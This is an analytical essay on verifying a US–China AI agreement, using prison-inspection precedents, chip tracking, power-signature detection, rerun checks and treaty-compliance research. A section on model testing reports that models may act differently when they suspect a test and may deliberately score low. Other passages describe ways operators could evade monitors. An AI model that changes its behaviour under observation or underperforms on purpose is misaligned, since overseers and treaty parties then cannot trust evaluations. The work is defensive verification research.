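The inspectors' impressions are mixed. The European committee reported that in many countries it now hears fewer allegations of police abusing suspects during interviews, and that in most countries the police no longer use violence to extract confessions. It also reported that ill-treatment had begun to return in places that had made real progress. Inspectors know the prisons better than anyone else outside the system, but they can't know what would have happened without their visits. Frequent visits probably reduce torture, though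 the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that repeated reviews by the torture committee do.

### When governments refuse entry

In October 2022 four members of the subcommittee went to Australia for a visit planned to last 12 days. Staff at a detention facility in Queanbeyan, New South Wales, turned them away. The Taipei Times (2022) quoted the state's corrections minister, Geoff Lee, as saying, "The officers did the right thing and refused them entry."

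The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Visit to Australia undertaken from 16 to 23 October 2022* (2023) reports that New South Wales refused access to every place of detention except federal immigration centres, and that Queensland kept the inspectors out of closed psychiatric and forensic units. The official list of sites lacked correct addresses and the number of people in each. The subcommittee suspended the visit after a week and asked for assurances by the end of January. It didn't get them and ended the visit in February 2023.

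The Australian Government's *Comments of Australia on the recommendations and observations addressed to it* (2024) called the refusals regrettable and said that each state is responsible for its own places of detention. Queensland's law hadn't allowed the inspectors in until a new law removed that barrier in June 2023. But three years later New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, where about three-quarters of Australians live, still hadn't nominated national visiting bodies. Australia had ratified the Protocol in 2017 without making sure that the states would let inspectors in.

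The subcommittee had suspended only three earlier visits, according to UTS's *UN torture prevention team halts Australian visit* (2022). Azerbaijan and Ukraine both let it return within months. The dispute in Ukraine was over buildings where the subcommittee suspected the security service of holding people. When the inspectors got in about four months later, they had the impression that someone had cleared some of the rooms.

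ISHR records that the Rwandan authorities obstructed private interviews and that many detainees said they were afraid of reprisals. The subcommittee suspended the visit in October 2017 and cancelled it in July 2018, its first cancellation in 11 years, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2019* (2019). Refusing entry breaks the Protocol, but the subcommittee can do little except leave and explain why. That embarrassed Queensland enough to change a law, but it doesn't seem to have worried Rwanda much.

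### Confidentiality in exchange for access

The subcommittee sends its report to the government and normally publishes it only if the government asks. By the end of 2025 it had sent 95 reports, of which 58 were public. Confidentiality makes governments more willing to open their prisons, and it lets inspectors return to see whether conditions have improved, which matters more to prisoners than publicity.

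But confidentiality can also keep abuse hidden. In October 2003 Red Cross delegates found prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off their visit, complained to the officers in charge and later described what they had seen in a confidential report. The public learned about the abuse the following April, from soldiers' photographs on television. The Red Cross could reply that it might never have been let in without promising confidentiality. Still, if voters and members of Congress had known, they could have demanded changes months earlier.

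The countries with the most to hide may also publish the least. By the end of 2025 the European committee had sent Russia 27 reports, and Russia had let it publish only four. The other 23 were about as many as the unpublished reports of all 46 Council of Europe members combined. Studying torture through published reports alone will therefore give a misleading picture. Even the UN's torture committee can't see the subcommittee's confidential findings.

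Publication is also the main penalty. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the subcommittee can ask the torture committee to publish the subcommittee's report. The torture committee first did this in November 2022, against Nicaragua, as ISHR noted. By then the report was eight years old. Nicaragua had failed to carry out the report's recommendations and hadn't answered repeated requests for a meeting, according to Scoop's *Nicaragua*. It has since stopped cooperating with the UPR as well, so the penalty doesn't seem to have persuaded it to cooperate again.

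Russia's withdrawal from the European treaty took effect on 1 November 2026, and the committee's president says no independent body from outside the country now monitors its prisons.

Rewards may work better on governments that are merely reluctant. A UN fund helps pay for carrying out the subcommittee's recommendations, but only those in published reports. Its grants are small, at about $25,000 for each of 16 projects in the latest round. In Europe, 20 countries have agreed in advance to the automatic publication of every report, which makes it harder for them to withhold a bad one.

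### What an AI agreement could borrow

The system of prison visits suggests several features for an AI agreement, but these are inferred from how the visits work, and nobody has tried them on AI.

States should consent to inspections before anyone is under suspicion. Ukraine's four-month delay was long enough to clear a few rooms. In the same time, an AI developer could finish a forbidden training run, which might take only a month, copy the model elsewhere and delete the records. So an agreement should specify which sites inspectors can enter and how many hours the operator has to let them in. Governments would probably often cite national security to refuse entry. The Protocol lets them do so only for a particular place and a limited time. An AI agreement could go further and treat any refusal beyond a fixed deadline as a violation.

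Before joining, each government would need to pass laws requiring the companies that own the data centres to open them to inspectors. Otherwise the American or Chinese government could promise access and then discover, as Australia did, that someone else can refuse it.

A national inspectorate could carry out most of the inspections. Its staff could have security clearances, visit every few weeks and get to know the sites. But the US and China wouldn't trust each other's inspectorates, so an international team would have to check their work. Suppose a national inspectorate approves 50 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. If the international team rechecks ten at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If only one data centre is breaking the rules, the chance is 20%. Spot checks would therefore often expose a lax inspectorate but usually miss a single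 well-hidden violation.

Inspectors should also be able to talk to engineers without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Interviewing 40 of the 200 staff for an hour each would keep the company from learning which engineer had contacted the inspectors. The Protocol's ban on punishing people even for false information would help too, because an engineer who has seen only part of a project may be honestly wrong about the rest. Inspectors would need to return later to check that the people they interviewed still had their jobs.

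The confidentiality rules need the biggest change, because the subcommittee normally reports only to the government it has inspected. A government wouldn't give up a training run if it could never read the inspectors' reports on its rivals. An AI agreement could keep the technical details secret and still require inspectors to tell every party whether a site had passed, failed or refused them entry. Publishing the full report could be the penalty for a government that obstructed inspectors. Companies would fear publication more than most prison services do, since the report might contain information their competitors want.

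An AI inspection would have to produce its verdict quickly. Although Albania has agreed to automatic publication, the European committee's report on a visit that ended on 2 February 2026 came out on 17 September, seven and a half months later (Council of Europe, 2026). In about half that time, by METR's estimate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles.

### Where the comparison breaks down

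Prisons are usually easy to find, and prisoners' families know where they are. But between 2002 and 2006, Poland, Romania and Lithuania let the CIA hold prisoners at secret sites, as the European Court of Human Rights later found. All three countries had joined the European committee's treaty, so its inspectors had the right to enter the buildings, but they didn't know where the buildings were. A secret data centre would create the same problem, and there would be no prisoners' families trying to find it.

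AI laboratories also hold trade secrets, unlike prison cells, so governments would want the power to reject inspectors they suspected of spying, much as they can reject outside experts under the Protocol. That power would need some limit, or governments could reject every competent inspector.

Neither the United States nor China has joined the Protocol, which would open their prisons to the subcommittee, even though it would find no commercial secrets there. Both admit chemical weapons inspectors, so they don't object to every kind of inspection.

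Prisoners also have a strong reason to tell inspectors the truth, at least if they believe they will be safe afterwards. Engineers may have less reason to, because they believe in the project or own shares in the company. A prisoner can describe what happened in a cell last month, but inspectors can't learn what chips were computing last month by looking at them. They would need the operator's records, or instruments that were already in place.

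## Checking AI rules inside data centres and laboratories

How hard it is to check an AI rule depends mostly on what someone has to see. Anyone can read a safety plan on a company's website, but to check a limit on training, someone has to find out what thousands of chips were computing last month.

### What each rule requires someone to see

The entries in this table are judgments based on the methods explained below, most of which no government has tried on AI.

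| Rule | Are reports and review enough? | Least intrusive adequate check | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Read the plan | Whether staff follow it |
| Report serious incidents | Partly | Auditors search a sample of the company's logs | Incidents the logs don't record |
| Declare AI chips | No, but they tell inspectors where to look | Compare the list with sales records, then look for random serial numbers on site | Smuggled chips and secret sites |
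| Stay below a limit on training compute | No | Sensors or network limits at declared sites, and reruns of some of the work | Training at undeclared sites |
| Test models before release | Only to show that someone ran a test | Outside testers use the model, with proof that the released model is the same one | How the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Avoid certain kinds of research | No | Resident inspectors, code review and interviews at known laboratories | Small experiments anywhere else |

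Self-reporting can be partly relied on for incidents, because an outside victim may notice a break-in that a government doesn't report. In September 2026 the United States and China discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). An accident that stays inside a laboratory has no outside victim, so an auditor would have to find it in the logs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says more generally that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

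Rules on military AI would be harder to check than anything in the table. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated how verifiable several kinds of agreement were at the time and would be after five years of serious preparation. They thought governments couldn't yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres but could after those five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". The understanding between Trump and Xi about human control of military decisions probably belongs in this category.

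### Counting chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that checking a training limit involves two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones, and both jobs start with counting chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a low-tech way to track AI chips. Each country lists its data centres and the AI chips in them, and updates the list whenever someone sells or moves a chip. Inspectors visit the data centres and look for a random sample of the listed chips by serial number. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits make it hard to take chips out.

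Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but its owner has secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing. If only ten chips are missing, the chance falls to 26%, but ten chips matter much less.

Inspectors also must check that the chips they are shown are real. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and used fakes to deceive inspectors. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged fakes were non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the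 identity of everyone who shows them round.

Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of 10 milliseconds comes from no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This shows that the chip is in roughly the right region without anyone having to enter the building, but it works only while the key stays secret.

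New AI chips are easier to track than those already in use. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies supply their fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that an agreement could track new AI chips from the factory to a monitored building because there are so few suppliers. For the millions of chips already in use, inspectors would have to rely on what the owners declared and whatever else they could find out.

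### Looking for undeclared data centres

The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as H100s and someone gathered them in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. This is a very loose upper limit on what the untraced chips could do, because a site with a million chips would draw over a gigawatt and be extremely hard to hide.

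Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the cooling towers they need look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In a test, Joshua Clymer's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

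Electricity records have a similar limit, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small AI cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out that a determined government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

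This matters more when the limit on training is lower. A month-long run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 1,000 H100s, a tenth as many as a run of 10²⁵. A draft treaty by Scher and others, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. Nobody could find such small clusters from above, so the draft relies on tracking the chips.

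### Finding out what declared chips are doing

One fairly simple method is to limit the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must keep sharing very large updates, whereas a chip answering questions only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything else.

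Training adjusts a model's parameters, and an update for a model with a trillion of them might take up two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would need more than four hours to send that update, but could send about 20,000 pages of text every second. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code. However, limits on connection speed would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

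Inspectors can also measure a site's electricity use. During a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving customers should not produce this rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a way of following this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that needs to take only two readings a second. The best disguise tested escaped detection over a whole day in up to 13% of cases, but in small experiments it made training take roughly two to four times as much compute.

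That result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulated data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might also pay four times as much for it. Scher and Thiergart aimed for checks that would make cheating more than a hundred times slower.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried something similar on real hardware, with a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. A program trained on recordings of permitted work flagged anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, if the recordings aren't what the owner claims, the program can fail without anyone noticing.

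One false alarm is not enough to estimate a rate. But if 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than a thousand an hour, so they would probably have to ignore alarms that came from only a few chips.

A power reading can suggest that chips are training a model, but it can't show which model or how. To find that out, inspectors need a record of the work. Devices on the network cables can copy the data that pass through or, to protect secrets, keep only a fingerprint, a short number computed from the data that changes if anyone alters them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves a cluster. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing by itself, but it lets inspectors detect whether the owner has changed the records later.

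Inspectors can then test the records by repeating some of the work:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, and logs the code and data used in between.
2. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A data centre that both sides trust loads the saved copy from the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training.
4. It compares the result with the next saved copy and tells the inspectors only whether the two match.

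Suppose a developer has divided a month's work into 1,000 intervals and lied about 20 of them. Repeating 100 intervals chosen at random gives an 88% chance of including at least one of those 20, and uses a tenth of the original computing.

Finally, inspectors add up the hours the chips worked. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 of them. If the owner can account for 95% of the month, only 360,000 chip-hours are unexplained, which is too few for such a run. But if 5% are unexplained every month, there would be enough for a run after two months. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so the hours they work don't exactly match the training they complete.

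More ambitious proposals would build monitoring into the chip itself, or put a small secure computer beside it in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Baker and colleagues think built-in monitoring could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing. But existing chips may not be secure enough, and owners would then have to replace them.

### Interviews and bans on research

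Interviews need no new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. AI inspectors could separately ask several engineers what a cluster was doing in a given month, then compare their answers with the power readings. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the engineer's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But this oversight could easily frighten the engineer into silence, and prison inspectors insist on private conversations to avoid the same problem.

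Interviews would be especially important for verifying a ban on certain kinds of research, because inspectors would have little else to examine. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s and their cooling draw about as much power as a home car charger, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

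A research ban could be at least partly enforced. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to notice. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the field. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, such as stationing inspectors permanently in the leading laboratories, as US regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI model could also read a company's code and report only possible violations.

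These measures might work fairly well at known laboratories. They would be much less effective against a small group working elsewhere, or against AI models that do the research themselves, because a copied model is harder to find than a scientist.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long it would take to prepare each method and how feasible it was.

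| Method | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Under 1 year | High |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | High |
| Interviews | Under 1 year | High |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Power and network readings compared with a baseline | Under 2 years | High |
| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | High |
| Repeating samples of declared work | 1–5 years | Medium |
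| Secure computers that monitor chips | 2–5 years | Medium |

Governments could start counting chips and interviewing staff fairly quickly if they agreed to, but the published tests of more technical methods are still small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network recorders with repeated computation on a single rack of H200 chips. Amodo builds such tools, so its confidence that they will work isn't independent evidence. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

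Researchers disagree about how soon these methods could support a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be feasible even if governments needed them very soon, as long as inspectors got enough access. Harack and colleagues think rules on data centre computing need years of preparation. The two groups differ mostly over how much access governments would tolerate. Inspectors who may read all the code have little need for sophisticated devices, but Harack and colleagues assume that some of the computing will be too secret for such access.

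Baker and colleagues think that interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around technical methods until research improves them.

They also disagree about small data centres. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors will have to cover far more buildings.

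Researchers' estimates sometimes differ because they have different cheats in mind. Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could use remote location checks within about a year, and they rate the checks highly effective. They are writing about export controls, where the usual cheat is a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, but the cheat they have in mind is a government with billions of dollars to spend and physical possession of the chips. Their estimate is therefore the safer one for a treaty between the United States and China.

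Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews seem to fit under oversight, repeated computation under proof, and monitoring devices under infrastructure. The researchers are cautious about all three, and say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

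There is some demand for work on checking AI rules. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of checking compliance.

### Who inspects whom

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked departing vehicles for a type of missile that a 1987 treaty had banned. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

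That arrangement was typical of treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, 47% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international body, compared with 5% in bilateral ones.

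International inspectors were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as the cameras and seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves at nuclear sites. But all ten clauses that forbade interfering with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties.

For an AI agreement with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new agency that monitors continuously and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. If only the United States and China joined, precedent suggests that they would inspect each other. Either kind of agreement could ban interference with satellites. But these precedents show what governments agreed to, not which inspectors caught more cheating. And many of the bilateral treaties dealt with American and Soviet missiles, which are much easier to recognise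 than a forbidden training run.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and the other government can't refuse. The convention has been in force since 1997, and Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected country has a powerful protector. Governments similarly go easier on their partners when they review one another's human rights records. Inspections may also go unused because governments settle their doubts in private, or because the threat of an inspection deters some violations.

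Under the Uppsala proposal, certain readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so nobody would have to make an accusation. This seems sensible for AI, since the main suspects would be great powers. False alarms would be manageable only if inspectors had enough staff. Kimpson and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand for a day's observation. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 large data centres would produce about one unnecessary inspection a day. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so that number isn't unrealistic, but it would be a heavy load for a new agency.

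### Why a model is harder to check than a chip

Testing a model's behaviour can be less reliable than checking a chip's serial number, because the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Good test results are less informative when a model suspects it is being tested, even though suspicion doesn't prove that it will change its behaviour. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to do something forbidden and it never does. If all 1,000 results are reliable, the testers can be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model seemed to suspect a test on 960 of those occasions, they can rely only on the other 40, and the true rate could be as high as 7%. Even those 40 may include cases where the model suspected a test without writing it down.

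Testers also have to know that the model they tested is the one the company releases. A secure part of a chip could help by running only code that both sides have approved and producing a fingerprint of the model, which would change if the company later changed the model. Scher and Thiergart point out that companies often modify models between outside testing and release, so an agreement would have to specify how much a model could change before testers had to repeat the tests.

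Even with fingerprints, inspectors would have to decide what to test. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they have to find the right questions and get the model to perform as well as it can. The developer might want a low score, or the model might act to get one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone will be able to prove that a sufficiently advanced model performed as well as it could.

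One partial answer is to monitor models in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing for a Tsinghua University centre, argues that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Someone other than the developer could hold these records. But inspectors would discover a dangerous model only after people had begun using it, and the records could expose customers' private conversations unless they were filtered.

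Relying on a rule that only bans the release of dangerous models would therefore be a mistake. Inspectors have a better chance of checking compliance with rules about chips and training, although these rules are cruder because a small model can be dangerous and a large one safe.

### Secrecy, spying and cost

The most serious objection is that inspectors could steal a model or learn how an army uses it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that this problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, but a data centre is more like a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon and belongs to a company with legitimate secrets.

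Researchers mostly reply that inspectors can learn whether the rules were followed without seeing the underlying evidence. A trusted data centre can repeat part of a training run and report only whether the results match, and checking limits on connections doesn't require anyone to look at the model. Governments could also keep AI chips away from military bases, so that inspecting the chips wouldn't expose the bases.

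The American inspectors at Votkinsk worked in roughly this way. They needed to know whether a banned missile was leaving the factory, which didn't require learning how to build one.

But someone has to build the trusted data centre and the monitoring devices, and either government could suspect the other of hiding spying equipment in them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides check, perhaps on neutral ground. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design of security hardware and scanning finished chips to confirm they match it. Nobody has shown that these measures would satisfy two governments with the skills and motives of the United States and China. Until someone does, the secrecy objection is a good reason to start with methods that don't need access to code.

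Inspectors could also spy. Scher and Thiergart mention that inspectors could live at the site and have limited contact with their own country. Such jobs would be hard to fill, because AI companies would also want to hire anyone skilled enough to inspect them, and may pay far more. International weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

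Baker and colleagues worry that whoever runs the checks could gain too much information and power, especially through devices that can switch chips off as well as monitor them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Cost is a weaker objection. A hundred inspectors paid $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year. By comparison, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million at about $30,000 each, and the largest AI companies own far more chips than that. Repeating a tenth of declared work would cost more, but inspectors could take smaller samples at sites that had raised no concerns. These checks would still need funding. Avellar and Grunewald describe the US agency that enforces chip export controls as short of staff and modern technology, and recommend leaving much of the checking to private auditors.

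Lost business could cost more than the inspectors do. Limits on connections would slow some legitimate work, and false alarms might interrupt more of it. If the parties couldn't agree on how to monitor a data centre, they could still switch off its chips and check that the power stayed off. That would prevent forbidden training there, but every hospital, university and business that relied on those chips would also lose access to them.

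## What follows when a violation is found

Inspectors can only report that a government has broken an AI agreement. The other governments have to decide how to respond. Since the early 1990s, scholars have disagreed about whether governments should help the offender comply or punish it.

### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued for helping governments that violate a treaty. They assumed that governments generally try to keep their treaties, though they admitted nobody could prove it. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to convert that record into a compliance rate. They still thought the assumption was reasonable. A government doesn't have to join a treaty it dislikes, and once it has joined, its officials tend to follow the rules because they don't have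 time to reconsider each one.

The managerial approach rests on the view that most violations aren't deliberate. A treaty may be unclear, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or its circumstances may change. On this view, penalties fix none of these problems, and sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective. The approach is instead to settle disputes by discussion, offer technical and financial help, and let each party see what the others are doing.

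The human rights committees work in much the same way, by questioning and advising governments. This works well when a minister wants to stop torture but can't control the police, and much less well when a government tortures on purpose.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that governments comply with most treaties but argued that this doesn't show penalties are unimportant. In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She hears very few mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and very few in another district that hasn't. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with treaties that lack penalties because those treaties require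 little of them.

Governments can choose easy treaties too. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The ban on executions had no depth for Iceland. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, had little, because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70% by 1985. Governments gain so little by breaking a shallow treaty that they comply without threats.

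Trade rules became deeper in the 1990s, and their enforcement became stronger. Under the old system, a government that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, made rulings and retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper rules without stronger enforcement. They admitted that some deep arms treaties from the end of the Cold War had no enforcement provisions, but thought the collapse of the Soviet Union might explain these exceptions.

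Their argument seems right for any treaty that a government could gain a lot by breaking, such as a limit on AI training. But some violations are accidents, and help and pressure can work together. In the mid-1990s Russia couldn't stop producing CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer, by the agreed date, partly because its factories couldn't afford to convert. The other parties to the ozone treaty offered money but also limited where Russia could export the chemicals, and Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000. In a later review of the research, Simmons noted that scholars had become more interested in testing specific mechanisms than in these labels.

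### How large a penalty has to be

Downs and colleagues used tariffs to show why deeper treaties need larger penalties. In their example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more by keeping its own tariff while the other cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When this situation repeats, a country can punish cheating by raising its own tariff again for a while. Dai notes that the repeated version has strongly influenced research on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

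If a country values each period's benefits at 95% of the previous period's, the threat works when:

extra gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + ...)

A longer punishment can deter larger gains from cheating. The threat of two periods of punishment can deter a country whose gain is up to 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. If the punishment is permanent, that limit rises to 19 times the benefit.

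In the tariff example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. The deepest cut that any threat of this kind can support is 37.19%, and it needs permanent punishment. Deeper cuts can't be sustained because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. These percentages apply only to this invented example, but the pattern should hold wherever the gain from cheating grows in the same way.

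The punishment only has to make the violator worse off than if it had complied. It doesn't have to resemble the violation or match the harm caused.

Governments may also notice a violation and do nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Japan's *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were both about 20% larger than their governments had announced. The British reportedly found out about the *Gorizia* in 1936, when it came into Gibraltar for repairs, but took no action. American officials knew or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé's 1961 article, which asked what should happen after detection, and conclude that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

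The same treaty also produced the kind of dispute Chayes and Chayes had in mind. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, although their limit was 33,000. The United States relied on another clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Whether that was cheating depends on how one reads the treaty.

### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and others published the first attempt to combine all the statistical research on whether treaties work. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies (Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). Only 82 of these gave enough detail to pool (Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?*), and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

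Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty, with worse human rights practices and more child labour, whereas the main postwar trade agreement was linked to less child labour.

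The team then compared treaties with different designs. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better when they had an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Among these treaties, provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference.

This is compatible with Simmons and Creamer's finding that repeated reviews reduce torture, because the two studies make different comparisons. Hoffman's team compared treaties that provide for oversight with treaties that don't, while Simmons and Creamer compared countries that had gone through more or fewer reviews under one treaty. If a treaty's reviews mostly happen late or not at all, its average effect would be small even if each review helped.

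There is also good reason to be cautious about the pooled results. In the project's plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) said they would combine different treaties and outcomes liberally, and warned that differences between the studies might cause problems. An average across child labour, carbon emissions and trade is hard to interpret, and it can hide a treaty that works well in some countries and badly in others.

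The team planned to measure each effect in standard deviations, but the published analysis converted results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02, and another estimates 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. The first has a Z-statistic of 5 and the second only 2, although the second effect is four times as large. Trade researchers can often study thousands of pairs of countries, which makes their standard errors small. Unless the team adjusted for this, trade treaties could look more effective partly because they are easier to study.

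Pooling studies doesn't remove the mistakes they share, either. The children's convention was linked to worse scores based on Amnesty International's reports, but nearly every country joined it in the 1990s, while those reports were becoming stricter. Fariss's criticism of the torture research may therefore apply here too.

The result for enforcement could also be a selection effect, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The 2016 plan defined enforcement more broadly, to include naming and shaming and pressure that states apply outside the treaty. Koremenos (2014) explains why judging enforcement by a treaty's text is risky. Some treaties leave out penalties because their members expect to enforce the treaty informally, and others because nobody intends to enforce it at all.

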